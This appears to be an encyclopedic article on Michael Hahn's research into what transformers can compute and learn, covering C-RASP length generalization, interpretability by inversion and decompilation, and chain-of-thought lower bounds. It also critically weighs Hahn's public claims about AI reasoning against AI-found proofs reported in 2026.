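Hahn's next project was about length generalization, which means succeeding on inputs longer than those seen in training. An ideal predictor would not fail at this, but transformers trained on short inputs sometimes handle much longer ones and sometimes break down, and no one could predict which would happen.

In 2021, Gail Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. In 2024, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that have a short program in a restricted version of RASP. They had good experimental evidence but no proof, and their version of RASP was not defined precisely enough to prove that a task has no program.

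Xinting Huang of Saarland University and Andy Yang of the University of Notre Dame led the work that filled these gaps. Zhou was a co-author, as was Andreas Krebs, with whom Hahn had written about formal languages in Tübingen. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a version called C-RASP, which Yang and David Chiang had introduced. The C stands for counting. At each position, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, add, subtract and compare such counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". Huang and colleagues added limited information about position, so that a program can also check nearby symbols and distinguish, for example, odd positions from even ones.

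Checking round brackets is a task that succeeds. The program, in words, is:

1. At each position, count the opening and the closing brackets so far.
2. Mark the position as bad if there are more closing than opening brackets.
3. Count the bad positions.
4. At the end, accept the string if there are no bad positions and the two bracket counts are equal.

The same program works at any length. Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program solves a task called flip-flop, though it looks easier. The input consists of the symbols a, b and e, and the task is to tell whether the last symbol other than e was a b. A recurrent network only has to store one bit. But counting the a's and b's does not show which came last, and looking at nearby symbols does not help when any number of e's can follow. Huang and colleagues also proved that no C-RASP program solves PARITY.

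Their main theorem links these programs to learning. For each length n, an idealised learner sees the correct outputs for all inputs up to length n/2 and chooses roughly the simplest transformer that fits them. "Simple" means few layers and heads, low numerical precision, small parameters and little attention between distant positions. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n once n is large enough. This holds because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from, and each wrong one makes a mistake on some input, which rules it out once the training data includes inputs of that length.

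To prove that transformers of the required kind can't do a task, they imagined cutting the input in half and giving each half to a different person. If such a transformer can do the task, the first person needs to send only about log n bits for the second to finish the computation. Copying an arbitrary string requires far more, so it falls outside the theory's guarantee, as does adding long numbers. A transformer can copy a string in which no symbol repeats, because it can look up the symbol it has just written in the original string and output the one after it.

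Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The results on eight algorithmic tasks matched the predictions. The team then turned to 17 formal languages that Goyal and two co-authors had collected in 2020. Recurrent networks do well on these languages, but transformers had given puzzlingly mixed results. The team found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized to longer strings on the 13 but not on the other four.

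This is a much more precise prediction than Hahn's 2020 proof could give, since a transformer can express all of these tasks in principle. But the theorem replaces gradient descent with a learner that sees every short input, fits them all perfectly and explicitly penalises distant attention, which ordinary training does not do. The theorem also does not specify how long the training inputs must be.

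### Tests and extensions in 2026

That last gap cannot be closed in general. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no algorithm can take a limit on program size and compute a training length that is always sufficient, even for C-RASP programs with two layers. Such an algorithm could decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, a problem known to be undecidable. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, as on real computers, a sufficient length does exist, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the program. Trained transformers often need much shorter lengths than this bound. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) narrows the difference by measuring strings in compressed form, which makes the bound polynomial.

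The predictions have held up fairly well. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 for languages with a C-RASP program and got steadily worse for the others.

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) ran a broader comparison of seven theories. They trained transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256, with three model sizes, nine ways of encoding position and five random starts. C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of 16 outcomes, and the next-best theory predicted ten.

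Two of the three errors involved bracket languages with limited nesting, which C-RASP wrongly classed as easy. The third involved a task that C-RASP classed as hard but transformers learned, which was to find the previous occurrence of the current symbol and output what followed it. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the third error to C-RASP treating attention as an even average over earlier positions, when real attention can search for particular content. But they tested C-RASP without information about nearby positions. Huang and colleagues had shown that the version with this information can handle forms of the task, so the error counts against the simpler version more than against the whole framework.

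Some of the 13 successes are also less impressive than they look. Altabaa and colleagues counted a task as solved if a single trained model managed it, and for round brackets with unlimited nesting, only one of 135 models did. On PARITY, the transformers could not fit the training data, so they were already failing before length became an issue. Altabaa and colleagues think the sensitivity theory comes closer to explaining that failure.

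C-RASP assumes a fixed set of symbols, a serious restriction in practice because longer problems often involve more objects. Hahn's group and researchers in planning removed this restriction in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) with an extension called C*-RASP. They applied it to checking whether a list of actions is allowed and reaches its goal.

One of their examples is a bag of coloured balls. If a red ball can be added only when the bag has none, and removed only when it has one, a transformer can tell whether the bag contains red by counting additions and removals. If the rules also allow actions that change nothing, such as removing red from a bag without any, only the last red action matters, and the task becomes flip-flop. Sarrof and colleagues proved that transformers can learn to check long plans when every action changes what it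 is supposed to change, or when actions only add facts. They also constructed planning problems outside these classes where the guarantee fails, including one based on the puzzle Lights Out that contains PARITY. Their experiments agreed with these results.

### Reading the algorithm inside a network

A correct prediction about behaviour does not show that a transformer runs anything like a C-RASP program. Huang and Hahn had already begun to study the internals of networks in a project with Goyal and Madhur Panwar. A network represents each position as a list of numbers, called an activation, which people cannot interpret directly. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) interprets an activation by finding other inputs that produce nearly the same one. If "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" produce nearly the same activation, but sentences about Mary do not, the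 activation encodes that the subject is John and little else.

Huang and colleagues could not try every possible input, so they trained a second network, the decoder, to propose candidates from a given activation. They then ran each candidate through the original network and measured how close the resulting activation was to the given one. This check rules out false matches, though the decoder may miss some real ones.

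They first trained a small transformer to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In the first layer, the activations encoded both the letter and its count. By the second layer, inputs with the same count but different letters were almost interchangeable, so the network had largely discarded the letter after counting. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by swapping activations between inputs and observing how the answer changed.

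Another transformer learned to add three-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, and InversionView showed that all its mistakes came from a flaw in how it predicted the first digit of the answer. The network combined the hundreds digits with the carry from the tens, but it did not reliably account for a carry from the ones. That carry matters in a sum like 445 + 357, where it raises the total of the tens digits from nine to ten.

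The method also worked on the small version of GPT-2, which learned from real text. Other researchers had found 26 attention heads that help it complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and had designed experiments to work out what the heads do. InversionView suggested a different interpretation for only three of them. Huang and colleagues also obtained readable results from a few heads in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Someone still has to inspect the samples and guess what they have in common, which becomes laborious in a large model.

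Huang, Bakalova and colleagues combined the two lines of work in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, a paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They translated trained transformers back into programs whose variables stand for symbols and positions, so that people can read them. The translation preserves the network's behaviour exactly if a linear operation can replace layer normalization. But it produces a line for every path through the network, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. The researchers therefore removed the parts that hardly affected the output, and replaced what remained with standard operations where they could. They accepted a program if it agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs.

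The translation of a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent letter in a string had 16,201,616 lines. Pruning left three, which count the letters and output the one with the highest count. A program for sorting numbers looked for the smallest number larger than the last one written. For copying strings without repeats, the researchers recovered the method that the 2024 framework had assumed.

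Where transformers generalised to longer inputs, the method produced short programs for all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of 14 formal languages. It failed on all six tasks where transformers did not generalise. This is the most direct evidence so far that some transformers generalise because they have learned a simple program. The method succeeded for brackets nested up to two, four or 12 deep, but failed for a depth of three because the linear replacement for layer normalization did not work. A network that the method cannot translate may therefore still contain a simple algorithm. The experiments used small networks trained on one task each, and it is an open question whether large language models contain such programs for particular tasks.

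### Later work on human cognition

Hahn also continued to study how people use language. The forgetful-reader model of 2022 had used one memory capacity for all readers. In *Lossy Context Surprisal Predicts Task-Dependent Patterns in Relative Clause Processing*, McCurdy and Hahn (2024) applied an extended version to three reading experiments whose results seemed to conflict. The model reproduced the main findings when its memory capacity was higher for some experiments than for others, which fits the idea that reading tasks differ in their demands on memory. Tao, Donatelli and Hahn (2024) used data from 79 languages and found that more frequent verbs appear in a greater variety of sentence patterns, which they interpreted as another sign of efficient communication.

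The largest step away from language was a theory of perception with Xue-Xin Wei, a neuroscientist at the University of Texas at Austin. People misjudge colours, angles and sizes in systematic ways, sometimes towards the values they expect and sometimes away from them, and researchers had proposed seemingly contradictory explanations. In *A unifying theory explains seemingly contradictory biases in perceptual estimation* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2024), Hahn and Wei showed mathematically that such a bias is the sum of three effects: a pull towards expected values, a push away from values that the brain encodes precisely, and a shift away from the ends of the possible range. The direction of an error depends on which effect is strongest. In The Daily Texan's *UT professor helps develop theory explaining why we have biases* (2024), Hahn explained that the brain receives incomplete information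 and fills in the missing pieces, sometimes wrongly. Hahn's later paper *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) extends this work to how people represent probabilities.

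## Hahn's public statements on what language models cannot do

Since November 2025, Hahn has spoken to the press about the weaknesses of language models, usually in connection with one of three awards. In November 2025 the DFG granted Hahn €1.4 million through its Emmy Noether Programme, which helps researchers set up their own group within four years of their doctorate. Hahn's group has five doctoral researchers. In March 2026 the DFG chose Hahn from 156 nominees as one of ten winners of the Heinz Maier-Leibnitz Prize, and each winner received €200,000 for further research. In September 2026 the European Research Council (ERC) awarded Hahn a Starting Grant of €1.5 million over five years for REALM, a project on reliable reasoning in language models.

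### The claims of November 2025

Hahn's fullest statement is in *Why does AI struggle with logical thinking?*, a Saarland University press release of 19 November 2025. Hahn says that language models fail to update when a situation changes and cannot apply logical rules systematically: "AIs are not yet capable of thinking logically." He adds that they often fail on nested information, for example when a court has to work out who is liable, under which law and after which sequence of events. He warns that a medical system could endanger patients if it confuses the order of symptoms, test results and medication.

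Two broader claims appear only in the university press office's paraphrase. According to the office, Hahn's team has proved that transformers make systematic errors that neither more training data nor better prompts can remove, and Hahn believes that the basic design has to change. Under the more cautious grant plan, the group will first study the theory of transformers, including how many layers they need, and only then look at hybrid systems or new architectures.

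Hahn's quoted statements also vary between releases. Saarland University's notice of 3 November 2025, *Emmy Noether grant awarded to Michael Hahn*, does not contain the sentence about thinking logically. There, Hahn says that a systematic approach based on rules "cannot yet be adequately represented in neural networks". Hahn also says that networks can hardly handle legal reasoning without errors, while the later release has Hahn saying that they cannot do such reasoning at all. The two texts use the same examples, so they are probably different edits or translations of the same remarks, which is a reason not to put too much weight on the strongest sentence.

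In January 2026, Hahn argued in the *Saarbrücker Zeitung* that language models need to be fundamentally improved, according to Saarland University's *Article in the Saarbrücker Zeitung about the potential of errors* (2026). Saarland University (2026) also announced a radio interview on Deutschlandfunk about how to stop AI from hallucinating, or making up facts.

In *Heinz Maier-Leibnitz Prizes 2026* (2026), the funder, DFG, credits Hahn with showing mathematically that transformers fail whenever every part of the input is relevant to the output. That claim is too broad, because transformers can recognise strings made up only of 1s, an easy task in which every symbol matters. In its June speech, the DFG said more carefully that transformers can draw logical conclusions only to a limited extent. Hahn's own comment, in Saarland University's *Prof. Dr. Michael Hahn Receives Heinz Maier-Leibnitz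 Prize* (2026), was about the group, from master's students to the professor: "We have all contributed equally to this success."

### People passing books around

To support the claim about changing situations, Hahn described a simple test in which several people pass two different books around and the model has to determine who holds which book at the end. The more often the books changed hands, the less accurate the models became. In its release, Saarland University did not give accuracy figures, name the models, refer to a published study or specify whether the models could write out intermediate steps.

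*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a test with a similar design, called HandSwap. Person A holds an apple, B holds a banana and C holds nothing. C swaps with B, then A with C, then C with A. The model has to say what C holds at the end, which is the banana.

Tasks like this are hard for a transformer that answers immediately, because every swap matters. The final arrangement shows whether the number of swaps was odd or even, so a system that could always work out the arrangement could also solve PARITY. The problem is probably harder still with five objects. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) explain in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* that complexity theorists believe no transformer can track the order of five objects through an unlimited series of rearrangements without chain of thought. But if each step names a book and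 its new holder, as in "Anna gives the atlas to Ben", only the last mention of each book matters. The task then resembles flip-flop, which transformers can express but do not reliably learn for longer inputs.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked inside language models as they processed descriptions of objects being put somewhere, moved or removed. The models gathered the relevant information all at once at the last token, when the question was clear, rather than updating a picture of the situation along the way. They handled removals with a tag that suppressed the object globally. The researchers predicted several kinds of error from this shortcut and then found them in the models' answers. Cancelling the tag solved part of the problem. These findings independently support Hahn's claim that models handle changing situations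 poorly, and they suggest a cause.

### How much chain of thought helps

Hahn's proofs about PARITY apply to networks of fixed size that receive ever longer inputs and answer without intermediate steps. Current models can write very long chains of thought, so how much the proofs matter in practice depends on how much those steps help.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, ICML 2025), with Hahn as senior author, examines how many reasoning steps are necessary. A transformer can solve PARITY by writing down the running parity, which takes one step per bit. Amiri and colleagues proved that a hard-attention transformer cannot do much better, since the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

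The proof builds on Hahn's method from 2020:

1. Fix part of the input so that every value in the network depends on at most c of the remaining symbols.
2. With H heads in each of L layers, fixing at most about c × H × L more symbols then determines the next step of the chain of thought. Repeat this for every step.
3. If the chain is short compared with the input, most of the input is still free at the end, but the answer is already determined.

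For PARITY this is impossible, because even one free bit can change the answer. The whole input influences which position a hard-attention head selects, so the result doesn't follow simply from the fact that every bit matters and the head attends to only one position.

The same method gives bounds for three other tasks:

| Task | Minimum length of the chain grows with | Method that works |
|---|---|---|
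| PARITY of N bits | N | Write the running parity |
| Multiplying two N-digit binary numbers | N, even for the middle digit alone | Use the Fourier transform, with length N log N |
| Median of N numbers | N | List the smaller half in order |
| Finding out whether a path connects two points in a graph with E links and V points | E log V | Search outwards from the starting point |

In experiments with PARITY on up to 500 bits, small transformers still succeeded when they wrote only every third step, but failed when they skipped many more. Replacing the steps with meaningless dots helped much less. In multiplication without a chain of thought, transformers made most of their mistakes in the middle digits, which are the most sensitive to changes in the input. Two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, wrote chains of thought that grew at least in proportion to the input.

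These bounds set a minimum number of reasoning steps for the tasks but don't rule them out. A few hundred steps for a few hundred bits is practical, but the number of steps becomes a problem for very long inputs and for attempts to train models to reason more briefly. The bounds apply only to the worst case and to hard attention. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether transformers with soft attention could learn much shorter chains. If such transformers cannot, the researchers expect that models will need external tools or better architectures even for some fairly simple problems.

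Transformers with chain of thought can be Turing-complete if the number of steps is unlimited. This means that they can simulate every Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any algorithm. Researchers already knew this for hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the ICLR conference in 2026, proved it for softmax attention, the standard form of soft attention. The proof uses a version of C-RASP with chain of thought, so it applies to transformers that should generalize to longer inputs, and not only to ones that someone could build by hand. Counting is enough when the input is a string of identical symbols, which amounts to a single number, but for arbitrary strings the transformer also needs information about the relative positions of symbols.

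Kraus and colleagues, with Hahn as co-senior author, proved that with a fixed set of symbols and standard position encodings, chains of thought that reliably generalize to longer inputs can only solve problems in TC0, the class that fixed-depth circuits can solve with gates that count. Transformers without chain of thought are already confined to this class. The obstacles are copying arbitrary text and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. To get around both, Kraus and colleagues used a format that gives every memory cell its own "signpost" symbol and records changes instead of values, so that the transformer can find the current value by counting. If the supply of signposts grows with the problem, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine.

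The researchers also tried these ideas on existing language models, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. For example, models were better at giving a variable's final value when comments in the code recorded each change to it. The university's remark about prompts is therefore misleading. A prompt cannot change what a network can compute in a fixed number of layers, but it can get the model to write useful intermediate steps or present the problem in an easier form.

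Teams of models are another way around the limits of a single pass. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025), which Hahn wrote with four co-authors, proves that dividing a task among agents reduces the total work by at most a constant factor, since one agent could play all the roles in turn. Dividing the task can still save time. For PARITY, N agents can combine their results in pairs and finish in about log N rounds. Questions like "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" can't be sped up this way, because each lookup depends on the previous answer. Voting works badly. If each agent sees the whole string but writes only about log N steps, the number of voters needed for PARITY grows faster than any polynomial. In tests with Llama 3.3, combining partial results also beat voting, especially on longer strings.

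### Limits after large-scale training

Most experiments on these limits used small networks trained on a single task, so a large model trained on vast amounts of text might overcome those limits. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), which Hahn supervised, tested this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to copy strings of up to 50 symbols, forwards or backwards, or find the symbol to the left or right of a given one.

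According to the C-RASP theory, direction should make no difference, while repeated symbols should make copying harder. But at these lengths, the models were consistently better at finding the symbol on the right and copying forwards, and they copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly. They also did poorly at finding the neighbour of a symbol's first occurrence, which is learnable according to the theory.

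The predicted weakness appeared in longer texts. The researchers asked models to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of Lorem ipsum, a mock-Latin filler text. Copying errors almost always began after a token that had several different continuations in the original. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, perhaps because the meaning helped them track their position in the text.

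Veitsman and colleagues then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 further on inputs of up to 100 symbols and tested it on inputs up to twice as long. The difference between left and right largely disappeared. The model made no errors on the six tasks that have a C-RASP program, but it did make errors on the four that don't. More training therefore corrected a bias that came from the training text, but not the errors that the theory attributes to the architecture.

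This is the best evidence for the claim that more data cannot fix some errors. But it comes from one fairly small model, and Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether the limit matters for models trained on very long inputs. They see the main risk in copying long, meaningless strings, such as DNA sequences or the identifiers programmers use for versions of their code. A model could avoid the risk by calling a copy-and-paste tool.

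### Logical thinking and the proofs of 2026

Within a year of Hahn's statement that AIs are "not yet capable of thinking logically", AI systems had produced proofs that are hard to reconcile with it. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson's blog post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) reports that the proof checker Lean has certified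 the result and that human experts have gone through it.

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by exact rules. Producing such a proof is the "systematic application of logical rules" that Hahn had described as beyond today's neural networks, so his 2025 statement is wrong as a general claim about AI. A narrower version is still defensible, because a system can make many mistakes before the checker accepts its work, and a finished proof does not show that the system's unchecked answers are reliable.

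The theorems are consistent with all of this, because they concern what a network of fixed size can do in one pass as its input grows without limit. The systems that found these proofs could write long arguments, work for days and have the results checked. Hahn's work with Jiang and colleagues implies that a transformer with enough intermediate steps can in principle carry out any algorithm, including a search for proofs. The same system might still fail at PARITY on a very long string if it had to answer without intermediate steps. The theorems also do not settle whether AI can handle a lawsuit, because no legal argument is nested to unlimited depth.

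Hahn had already made milder claims in Saarland University's *ERC Starting Grant* (2026), published on 3 September, five days before the Navier–Stokes proof came out. Hahn says there that language models "still struggle with sequences of interdependent events", especially when the information comes from different sources. The example is a staff rota that depends on when materials arrive, which production steps need them and when the goods are due. Hahn adds that models have trouble distinguishing very similar pieces of information, such as descriptions of molecules that differ only in small ways. These claims are about reliability, and they fit the research on changing situations better than the sweeping statement of 2025 did.

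The emphasis also moved from architecture to training. In REALM, Hahn wants to use real-world tasks to develop a theory of how training conditions affect the reasoning a model learns, so that researchers can predict and prevent errors. This doesn't necessarily mean that Hahn's views on architecture, the subject of the Emmy Noether project, have changed. Hahn's stated goal for REALM is to make language models more reliable and cost-effective and to "help pave the way for trustworthy AI". In the announcements of the three awards, Hahn does not comment on AI alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation.
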